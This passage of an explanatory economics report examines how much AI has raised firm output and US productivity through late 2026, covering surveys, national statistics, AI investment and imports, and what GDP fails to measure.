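Output can rise even if pay and hours stay the same. A salaried accountant who finishes a report early and starts on another produces more in the same hours for the same pay. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported an average time saving of 3%. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, the increase would have been visible in the records. But the researchers had no data on firms' revenue after 2022, so they could not test whether output rose.

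The best evidence on revenue comes from executives. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US executives, most of them chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees, and used those answers to calculate a second estimate of AI's effect on output per worker.

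| Gain in output per worker from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' direct estimate | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Calculated from revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

On the second measure, at least three quarters of firms had no gain in 2025. Still, an average gain of 0.6% in one year is about five times the yearly rise in Acemoglu's forecast, even after he adds capital.

Baslandze and colleagues think the two measures differ mainly because better work takes time to bring in revenue. Their evidence is that the direct estimate for 2025 matches the revenue gain expected for 2026. But the 2026 figures are only expectations, and executives may also overestimate what AI does for them, as METR's programmers did. Revenue gains may also overstate the benefit to the economy, because they were largest at firms that used AI to improve their products or reach more customers, and some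 of those customers may have come from competitors.

### How a 30% saving becomes less than 2%

The table uses the surveying firm from the earlier examples to show where a large time saving can be lost. The firm's ten surveyors work a total of 16,000 hours a year, complete 2,000 surveys and spend half their time writing reports. Suppose a trial finds that AI cuts the time needed to write a report by 30%. All the numbers in the table are invented, but the losses they describe are common.

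| What happens | Hours still saved | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| The surveyors use AI for half of their writing | 1,200 | 7.5% |
| They spend 400 hours checking and correcting its drafts | 800 | 5.0% |
| They spend 200 of the saved hours on things other than surveys | 600 | 3.8% |
| An outside reviewer has time to approve only 40 more reports | about 300 | 1.9% |

The largest loss comes from work done without AI. The surveyors visit houses and write half of their reports without it. In Epoch AI's survey, the share of people who used AI for a task they perform ranged from 25% for keeping records to 57% for designing software, and in most cases AI did only part of the task.

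Checking and correcting AI's output takes time that a trial may not count. Epoch AI found that workers used about two thirds of AI's output with minor edits at most, and revised another 27% more heavily. About one in six tasks took longer with AI than before. Some workers may have chosen to do these tasks more thoroughly, which would improve quality but save no time.

For AI to raise output, workers also have to spend the time it saves on something valuable. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, but those tasks may matter less. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would once have taken days, even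 though the project hardly needed one. METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. When it could inspect the results of workers who claimed a gain of tenfold or more, it found the claims overstated.

The surveying firm has to wait for its reviewer, just as programmers who write code faster have to wait for colleagues to check it. The 40 extra surveys bring in $20,000. After $4,000 for fuel and other purchases and $2,400 for AI subscriptions, value added rises by $13,600, or 1.7%.

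If the firm found a second reviewer, it could complete 79 extra surveys instead of 40, and value added would rise by about 3.7%. That is more than double the gain from the same AI with one reviewer, because the second reviewer would remove the delay at the next step. The company that He and colleagues studied did something similar when it moved much of its code review to machines.

### Newer models and redesigned work

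All of these studies describe AI that has since improved. The Danish records end in December 2024, before coding agents were widely used. The two company studies of programmers end in April 2026. Opus 4.6, the newest model He and colleagues mention in their study period, scored about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a tenth of Fable 5.2's score. The gain to firms has probably not grown tenfold, for the reasons the surveying firm illustrates, but nobody has yet published a comparable study of how the newest models affect a company's output.

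Comparing AI users with non-users also misses AI's effects on the non-users. If AI users create extra checking work for non-users, the non-users' output falls and the comparison overstates the firm's gain. If non-users benefit from tools and documents that AI users produce, the comparison understates the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard found that some workers who had never used a chatbot had taken on new tasks because of AI.

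Most of the trials gave AI to people whose jobs otherwise stayed the same, so they cannot show what a firm would gain by redesigning its work, or what a new firm could do if it were built around AI from the start. A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, which Imas also reviews, comes closer to testing such a redesign. Normally two radiologists read every scan. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one that used AI and needed far fewer readings by people.

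The number of readings fell by 44%, from about two per woman to little more than one, and the radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under the old procedure. The reduction in readings came from dropping a step that had always needed a second person. A trial of how quickly each radiologist reads a scan would have missed it. Showing that the new procedure was safe also took a carefully controlled trial with more than 100,000 women, and few firms test changes to their work so thoroughly.

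## What national statistics show up to late 2026

Most firms have gained little from AI so far, but American productivity as a whole has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s. Economists disagree about whether AI is one of the reasons.

### Productivity growth in the United States

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output also grew at 4.9%, and hours worked did not change.

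| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The 4.9% figure proves little because it covers only one quarter. Productivity rose by about 1.2% in those three months, and would grow by 4.9% over a year if that pace continued. Converting to an annual rate multiplies any error in the quarter's data by about four. The bureau first estimated 3.6%, and nearly all of the revision to 4.9% came from finding an extra 0.3% of output. Growth over the whole year changed much less, from the 2.1% first reported in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. Even after the first GDP figures for the quarter came out, Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways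 from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, expected productivity growth of only slightly over 2%.

The economy probably had a strong quarter. Gross domestic income, which adds up what people and firms earn instead of what they spend, grew at 4.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But if productivity grew 2.4% over the year and at a rate of 4.9% in the last quarter, growth in the other three quarters averaged only about 1.6%.

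The longer averages are more informative. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, only slightly above the average since 1947, and below the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. So far, growth has returned to normal after an unusually weak decade.

The 2.3% also includes the pandemic, when measured productivity jumped and then fell back. In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson attributes most of that swing to changes in who was working and how intensively businesses operated. He dates the start of the lasting acceleration to mid-2022 and puts growth since then at about 2.2% a year. A decade of growth at that rate would leave income per person 7% higher than a decade at 1.5%.

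Workers' share of this output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Models of automation predict a falling labour share, but the American share had been declining since about 2000, long before generative AI. The share also falls whenever output jumps and pay does not, so the record low partly reflects the same strong quarter.

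### Building data centres and using them

AI enters GDP in two ways. When a company builds a data centre, the spending counts as investment straight away, even if the data centre never produces anything useful. When a surveying firm uses AI to complete more surveys, the extra surveys count as output.

The two affect growth differently. Suppose companies spend $10 billion on data centres in one year and $15 billion in each of the next two. The spending adds $5 billion to GDP growth in the second year and nothing in the third, because it has stopped rising. If it then fell back to $10 billion, it would reduce growth. The surveying firm's extra output continues for as long as the firm uses AI.

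Much of the spending also goes abroad. If $6 billion of a $10 billion data centre pays for imported chips and servers, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion. US GDP rises by $4 billion, which pays for domestic work such as construction and wiring. Statisticians subtract imports only because investment already includes them, so an imported server does not change GDP. The $6 billion adds to the GDP of the countries that make the equipment, although some of it pays for American chip design, which US GDP only partly includes.

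Counting only the imports or only the investment leads to opposite mistakes. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), reported that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back. It counted the imports but not the matching investment.

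In a widely quoted calculation, the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information-processing equipment and software, which made up about 4% of GDP. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1%, as Zacks reports. Furman's figure doesn't subtract imports, so it measures technology's contribution to growth in spending rather than in American production.

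For 2025 as a whole, estimates that allow for imports are much lower. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* reports that Goldman Sachs economists argued that imports cancelled out AI investment completely. Its own estimate is a contribution of 0.4 percentage points, and Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) finds the same. The first official estimate of growth in 2025 was 2.2%, so 0.4 points would be less than a fifth of it.

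The investment boom continued in the third quarter of 2026. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 16.1%, with equipment up 21.8% and intellectual property, which includes software and research, up 13.6% (牛, 2026, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*). In the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). GDP grew at a rate of 4.3%, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*) attributes the revision to the AI build-out, software and consumer spending.

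Imports again offset much of this. Economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly uses American labour. It may also leave out chips that companies had imported but not yet installed, since those count as inventories rather than investment. AI's net contribution in the quarter was therefore probably positive, but far smaller than the investment figures alone suggest.

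None of these calculations shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Baker argues that data centres are drawing construction workers away from other projects, and that investment in other buildings has fallen since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, making equipment more expensive for everyone else. He also thinks richer households are spending more because their shares have gained value, and much of that gain comes from enthusiasm about AI. The first two effects make AI's contribution smaller than the accounts imply, and the third makes it larger.

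The boom can raise measured productivity before anyone uses the new data centres. *Productivity Bite* points out that building and equipping them takes a lot of capital and relatively little labour, so a shift towards this kind of investment raises output per hour. Faster productivity growth alone therefore doesn't show that AI has made its users more productive.

### Whether the payoff began in 2025

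Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the paper on the productivity J-curve, thinks AI's benefits have begun to appear. In February 2026 he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. Ma (2026) describes his argument in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing well. If the economy produced more with hardly any extra workers, each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson concluded that businesses were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase".

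Brynjolfsson also pointed to a small group of companies that use AI agents to complete whole sequences of work in hours instead of weeks. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics found a similar pattern in information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a new trend.

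The GDP figures soon became less favourable to his argument. When he wrote, forecasters expected growth at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. Days later the first official estimate was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, and the latest figure is 0.2%. That difference lowers growth between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 by nearly a percentage point, but it affects the average for the year less. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) estimated productivity growth of about 1.9% in 2025, just below its long-run average.

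A more serious objection comes from breaking down the sources of growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, a set of quarterly estimates, adjusts for how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment. If orders surge and the ten surveyors skip their breaks to fit in more visits, their output per hour rises even though their tools and methods have not improved. Removing this effect from TFP gives a better measure of underlying technology and efficiency.

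The table is based on the bank's figures for the year to the second quarter of 2026. The first row is labour productivity growth minus TFP growth.

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 |
| Heavier use of workers and equipment | 1.5 |
| Underlying TFP | −0.4 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

Three quarters of the growth came from using existing workers and equipment more heavily, which cannot continue for long. Capital, including the new data centres, accounted for much of the rest, while underlying total factor productivity (TFP) fell.

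One weakness of these estimates is that the bank has to infer how hard people work from other data. The estimates also date from August and do not cover the strong third quarter. It is also implausible that American businesses became less efficient in a year when their technology improved so much. The J-curve could explain a fall in measured TFP, but only during the investment phase, so the figures fit the J-curve better than they fit Brynjolfsson's claim about where the economy is on it.

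The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides the past 70 years into periods of fast and slow productivity growth. It estimates the probability that the last quarter of 2025 was in a fast period at about 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on underlying TFP.

Neither probability is conclusive, because the model is slow to detect booms. When the economists ran it using only data up to 1997, the results still didn't show clearly whether a boom had begun, although productivity growth had picked up in 1995. Labour productivity gave a more optimistic signal than TFP then too. A boom can therefore begin with weak TFP growth, but the economists chose a period that they knew was followed by a boom. To learn whether the pattern predicts booms, they would also have to count the times it appeared and growth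 stayed slow.

### Industries that use more AI

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have risen more in industries that use AI more. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City paper, examined this with data up to mid-2025. It found that productivity had grown by about 2.5% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s, but that a few industries accounted for most of the gain. The industries that contributed least, which produce about 64% of output, together added nothing. Retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate contributed the most.

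Productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, and differences in adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries. This is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because some of the heaviest users, such as information companies, were already among the largest contributors to productivity growth before the pandemic. An industry that is good at using new technology might adopt AI early and grow quickly for other reasons.

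Comparing each industry with its own past removes much of this problem, so Çakır Melek and Miller also looked at how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s. AI adoption accounted for only 3% of the variation in those changes. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, although fewer manufacturers reported using AI.

Syverson ran a similar test in August 2026. He compared the rise in each sector's contribution to productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the share of its firms using AI in 2025, giving larger firms more weight. Contributions rose more in sectors with higher adoption, but the relationship was too weak, given the small number of sectors, to rule out chance.

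Retail has a large effect on Syverson's result because it sped up a lot while using little AI. Without it, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit. Retail would be an odd one to drop because, as The Economist notes, much of the American productivity revival of the 1990s took place there, as computers transformed logistics and stock management.

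Both tests would probably miss a modest effect. More than half of Syverson's later period came before ChatGPT, and both sets of data end before coding agents spread widely in 2026. The adoption rates also count any firm that uses AI, so a company that drafts a few emails with AI counts as much as a company of the same size that has rebuilt its work around it. The results are evidence against AI as the main cause of the acceleration up to 2025, but they are consistent with an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

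### Other reasons for faster growth

The timing also suggests that something other than AI started the acceleration. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) points out that productivity growth picked up before most companies had adopted AI. AI investment was still small in mid-2022, and ChatGPT came out only that November. Syverson notes that Americans had been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. Job changes can raise productivity by moving people into work that suits them better, and new businesses can raise it by replacing less efficient ones.

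Changes in who was working may have added to productivity growth in 2025. The Economist argues that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from low-productivity industries such as farming and construction, and that a sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect. Average productivity can rise this way even if no worker produces more.

For example, suppose that 90 workers each produce $80 an hour and 10 produce $40, for an average of $76. If two of the lower-productivity workers leave, or 2% of the workforce, the average rises by 1% to $76.73, while total output falls by 1%. If only 0.5% of the workforce left, the average would rise by about a quarter of a per cent. Such departures could explain part of one year's productivity growth, but they would have to be repeated every year to keep growth high.

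Weak hiring is harder to interpret. Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, even as GDP grew strongly (Mutikani, Reuters, 2026). AI may have let them produce more without hiring. Or they may have been unsure that demand would last and asked their existing staff to do more, as the San Francisco Fed's figures for the preceding year suggest. In the second case, firms will eventually have to hire or turn down work, and productivity growth will slow.

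A rough calculation in The Economist puts AI's maximum contribution to productivity growth at about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. The share of American working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. The calculation multiplies that increase of 1.6 percentage points by 15% to 30%, the productivity gain that studies in real workplaces typically find on tasks where people use AI.

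The magazine calls this figure almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers spend all the time they save on productive work. But it is close to the 0.6% gain for 2025 that Baslandze and colleagues calculated from executives' answers. Annual productivity growth since mid-2022 has been about 0.7 percentage points higher than in the 2010s. AI could therefore account for a substantial part of the extra growth in 2025 and 2026, but it cannot explain why growth picked up in 2022.

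### Evidence from other countries

Firms in Britain and Germany can use the same AI models as American firms, but the United States has had an exceptional boom in building data centres. Comparing these countries could help separate the effect of using AI from the effect of investing in it. *Productivity Bite* suggests a comparison with Europe, and notes that the United States has historically adopted new technology somewhat faster, as it did from the mid-1990s. If American productivity pulls ahead again, either faster adoption or greater investment could explain it. If productivity rose in a country with many AI users and few new data centres, that would be clearer evidence that using AI increases it.

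Managers have so far reported little sign of productivity gains from AI. *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) describes a survey by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and his colleagues of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Economist reports that the executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and that nine out of ten saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Their answers are less reliable than output data, since a manager may not notice a 1% gain among the year's other changes, but they make it unlikely that AI had produced large gains at most firms in these countries by early 2026.

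## What GDP leaves out

American productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to its long-run average. AI may not have had a large effect yet, or it may have had one that the official figures miss. These figures leave out the investment in reorganisation behind the productivity J-curve, some of the income from designing AI chips, much of the improvement in AI itself, and most of the value that people get from using AI at home.

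Output missing from GDP lowers measured growth only while the missing share is rising. If measured GDP were 5% too low every year, its growth rate would still be right. For the statistics to miss one percentage point of growth a year in an economy of about $30 trillion, the output they leave out would have to rise by about $300 billion every year.

### Chips designed in America and made abroad

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, designs them in the United States and pays companies such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) explains how US GDP leaves out most of the value of that design work. Suppose Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker builds the chip into a server, which it sells to an American data centre for $50,000. Nvidia added $30,000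 of the $50,000, and foreign firms added the other $20,000.

| | Correct entry in US GDP | Actual entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| **Total** | **+$30,000** | **$0** |

American GDP leaves out Nvidia's export of a chip made in Taiwan because customs records cover only goods that cross the American border, and Nvidia sells the chip while it is still abroad. Statisticians would record a licence fee for the design as an export of intellectual property, but no foreign firm pays Nvidia one. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave Nvidia's margin out of Taiwanese GDP, so no country's GDP includes it. Apple also has its phones made abroad, but it sells them in America for more than their import price, and American GDP includes the difference.

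Epoch AI uses the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in for the missing income, and estimates that official figures understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the year to mid-2026. *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an earlier Goldman Sachs calculation that found a similar gap. The bank's economists started from company revenues and estimated that AI had raised annual growth by 0.3 points since 2022, of which the official figures included only 0.1.

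Estimates that subtract imports from AI investment therefore understate the boom's value to the American economy. But the income they miss comes from selling equipment for AI, so it doesn't show whether AI makes its users more productive.

Epoch AI also calculates that the gap could reach almost two percentage points of growth a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing at their current exponential rate. The missing income would then have to rise by roughly $600 billion in a single year, whereas Nvidia's entire US pre-tax income was around $120 billion in the year to January 2026. The projection is useful as a warning about the method, but it depends on an extraordinary rise in one company's profits.

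A gap that large would also show up in gross domestic income, which should equal GDP and does include Nvidia's profits. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, gross domestic income grew at an annual rate only 0.1 percentage points above GDP's in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This is only a rough check, since gross domestic income has its own errors, such as missing earnings that people hide from the tax authorities. Those errors could hide a 0.3-point gap, but they would be much less likely to hide a two-point gap.

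Under international guidelines from 2025, sales like Nvidia's count as exports. The bureau took five years to adopt the previous update, so the gap could persist for the rest of the decade.

### How statisticians chain real GDP

To combine surveys, haircuts and computers in real (price-adjusted) GDP, statisticians weight each product by its price, so they have to choose which year's prices to use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates growth from each period to the next twice, once with the earlier period's prices and once with the later period's, and takes the geometric mean. It then links these growth rates into a *chain*. In effect, each product counts in proportion to its current share of spending, much as each task does in Hulten's theorem.

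Suppose a country spends 2% of its income on translation. Over ten years the price falls by 90%, people buy ten times as much, and nothing else changes, so they still spend 2% on it.

| Prices used as weights | Growth in real GDP over ten years |
|---|---|
| First year's prices | 18% |
| Last year's prices | 1.8% |
| Chained every year | 4.8% |

At the first year's prices, the thousandth page of translation counts for as much as a page did when translation was expensive, while at the last year's prices even the first page counts for almost nothing. Chaining uses the prices people faced along the way and gives a gain of a little under 0.5% a year.

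The gain is smaller if people don't want ten times as much translation. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they buy about three times as much and spend the rest of the savings on other things. Real GDP then rises by 2.8%, and translation's share of spending drops from 2% to 0.6%. If the price of translation falls by another 90%, GDP rises by only 0.9% more. Translation is then a hundred times cheaper than at the start, but real GDP, measured correctly, is less than 4% higher.

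If statisticians missed the lower price in the first version of the example, they would see people spending the same 2% as before and conclude that those people were buying the same amount. Measured growth would then be almost half a percentage point a year too low.

### AI that improves faster than the statistics show

Prices are hard to track when the product keeps changing. For computers, according to Conversable Economist, statisticians estimate what a machine with the same characteristics would have cost in another year. By that measure, the price of a computer fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, but buyers in 2018 chose better machines, so they did not pay three quarters less.

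Korinek and McKelvey (2026) make a similar adjustment for AI in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They estimate how much electricity American data centres use for AI, convert it into hours of work by each type of chip, and value those hours at rental prices. They then add a profit margin on AI services and subtract the cost of power and labour. By this measure, AI output was about $250 billion in 2025, close to the revenue of American passenger airlines and less than 1% of GDP. It had grown by about 145% in a year.

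One estimate adjusts for quality by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level on standard tests. The price per token at each level fell by about 97% a year. Newer models write longer answers, so the effective price fell less, by 94%. In other fast-moving industries, a fall of 20% to 30% a year is unusually large. A dollar bought about 16 times as much AI as it had a year earlier, and spending more than doubled. Once the training of new models is included, AI output grew by more than 2,000% in 2024 and again in 2025.

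GDP barely moves partly because AI's share of spending is so small. Its price falls nearly as fast as its quantity rises, as happened for decades with computer chips. GDP also barely moves because firms buy much of this AI to make something else. If the surveying firm spends $2,400 a year on AI, GDP counts the surveys, and the AI is one of their costs. Suppose statisticians discover that the firm received 16 times as much AI for its money as they had thought. They have to raise their estimates of the AI company's output and the surveyors' use of AI by the same amount. The two corrections cancel out, so the discovery changes which industry is credited with higher productivity but doesn't change GDP.

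The corrections do not cancel when households, governments or foreign customers buy the AI, or when a company invests in training a new model. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI improvement would have added two percentage points to real growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if all of it had passed directly into final products. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that the missing output has much effect on today's headline figures.

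Even the bound may be too high, because AI's price falls so far within a single year. If the 90% fall in the price of translation had happened in one year, the method in the table would have given growth of 9.6% instead of 4.8%. If the weights change continuously as AI's price falls and its share of spending rises, the missing growth is about 0.6 percentage points in 2024 and 1.3 in 2025, by a rough calculation.

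Measuring AI by computing power and test scores can also exaggerate its value. A surveying firm that gets 16 times as much AI for its money still needs only one report per house. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people often use powerful models for simple jobs, and that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. Growth of 2,000% is a reasonable estimate of how fast the supply of AI is expanding, but a poor estimate of how much its users benefit.

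Statisticians face a smaller version of this problem when companies add AI to existing software. Suppose a subscription goes from $20 to $24 a month when the supplier adds an AI assistant. If customers value the assistant at $4, they get 20% more for 20% more money, and there is no inflation. If they never use it, the whole increase is inflation. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that software prices have risen and that added AI features may be part of the reason. If statisticians count the charge for a useful feature as inflation, they understate real growth.

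Better figures may come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026). They would bring together activity that the accounts now record under cloud computing, software and other industries.

### Free chatbots and unpaid work

GDP values a product at its price, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing however useful it is. To estimate what users gain, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount shows what share of users value a month of access at more than that amount.

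| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that updates the survey. All the increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly. For comparison, consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025.

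Half of the users in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11, so most of the total comes from a minority who value it far more. Their answers are also the least certain. One respondent in eight refused even $500, and the researchers counted $500 as their limit, which makes the total too low. But the question was hypothetical, and people may refuse money more readily in a survey than in life. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of goods such as Facebook and smartphone cameras, used experiments that gave people a reason to answer truthfully.

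Nearly half of the respondents also used AI at work, so part of the value they reported may come from output or pay that GDP already includes. More fundamentally, GDP leaves out this kind of benefit for every product. Somebody who pays $4 for a coffee that is worth $7 to her gains $3, which national accounts don't record. Adding the full $183 billion to GDP would therefore count this benefit for AI but not for other products.

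The yearly increase is more informative because it measures a benefit people did not have before. The total rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.2% of GDP, so including the total in GDP would have raised growth over that year by about 0.2 percentage points.

GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. Suppose a household that used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return now prepares it with a free chatbot. This removes $300 of accounting from GDP. GDP recovers if the household spends the money on something else and the accountant finds another client. The household then has both the tax return and whatever it bought, but GDP does not count the return because nobody sold it.

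GDP can also rise without people being better off. Nguyen notes that accidents, pollution and natural disasters can raise it, because people spend money on repairs. AI could have the same effect if it made fraud cheaper and households paid for protection. Their spending would count as consumption, although it would only restore the safety they used to have for free. Even real growth can reach few people. If statisticians added Nvidia's missing design income, GDP would rise by tens of billions of dollars, most of it profit that already belongs to the company's shareholders.

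### The price of light and the arrival of new goods

Lighting is the best-known example of a technology that official prices failed to capture. Households replaced candles with oil lamps, then gas, then electric bulbs. Traditional price indexes tracked the price of each product, but not how much light it gave. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus measured the price of the light itself and found that traditional indexes had overstated the rise in its price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents his data as the working time needed for a fixed quantity of light.

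An error of that size comes to between 3.5% and 4% a year. If light made up 1% of spending throughout, correcting the error would add only about 0.04 percentage points to annual growth, and output after two centuries would be 7% or 8% higher. That seems a tiny gain for a change that let ordinary families read, work and walk outside after dark. Nordhaus nonetheless concludes that real wages and output may have grown much faster than the official record shows. For that to be true, statisticians must have made similar mistakes about many other products, and light may be an extreme case.

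Better price data would fix Nordhaus's problem, but Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP would be a poor measure of progress even if statisticians recorded every price perfectly. In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. People still have all the food they would have had, and music too. But real GDP growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending. It is 3% when music takes half of all spending, and it falls towards 1% as people get their fill of food and spend a growing share on music.

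If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall again. People would have the same amount of food and no music, just as they would have without the invention, yet measured GDP would be lower. Real GDP depends on how the economy got there as well as on what it now produces. Trammell shows that this problem goes away if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy the same mix of goods as poorer ones, only more of each. But richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food.

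In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an economy that produced only horses. Doubling the number of horses would double its real GDP, and with enough horses its GDP could exceed that of any modern country. But however many horses it produced, its people would still not have what an ordinary American family has today.

Trammell uses books as an example. Anyone can now open as many free copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, so its supply is in effect unlimited, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In his model, every product goes through this cycle. The supply of each one grows faster and faster until it is unlimited and free, but by then people spend their money only on newer products. Real GDP in the model grows at a constant rate forever.

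Here the slow-growing products are new inventions, whereas in Baumol's cost disease they are old services such as haircuts. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady, and it would fit the 2% trend in American incomes well. But the result depends on output of new products growing more slowly than output of old ones, and some new products, such as computer chips, have grown far faster than food or music. GDP will reflect much of the gain from AI if it mostly makes existing products cheaper, but if it mostly creates new ones that are scarce at first, people's lives could change a great deal while growth stays near 2%.

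### Whether faster growth could be hidden

Economists have had this argument before. When the computer-era boom ended in 2004, American productivity growth fell by more than half, just as smartphones and social networks spread. Some suspected that growth had not slowed and that statisticians were missing the value of free and fast-improving digital products. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that $2.7 trillion of output a year, or about $8,400 for every American, would have to be missing for this to explain the slowdown.

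He could not find it. Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that produced or used more digital technology. The highest published estimate of people's gains from the internet, which valued their time online generously, was less than a third of the missing sum. If digital industries had produced the full missing sum, their output per worker would have risen by 363% in 11 years.

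Syverson also compared national income with GDP. If companies had paid workers to make products that they then gave away, income would have exceeded recorded GDP. Income did exceed GDP, but the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and the extra income was profit rather than wages. He did not regard any one of these tests as decisive. Together they make it very unlikely that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown, though it could explain a small part.

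Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion but doubt that it will hold for AI. People had to spend their own time and attention to benefit from smartphones and the internet, which limited how much value statisticians could miss. AI may instead replace human work, which would weaken that limit. This is a good reason to build better statistics now, but a weaker reason to expect a large boom that GDP misses. An AI that replaced many workers would help make houses, medicines and other things that people pay for, and GDP counts those.

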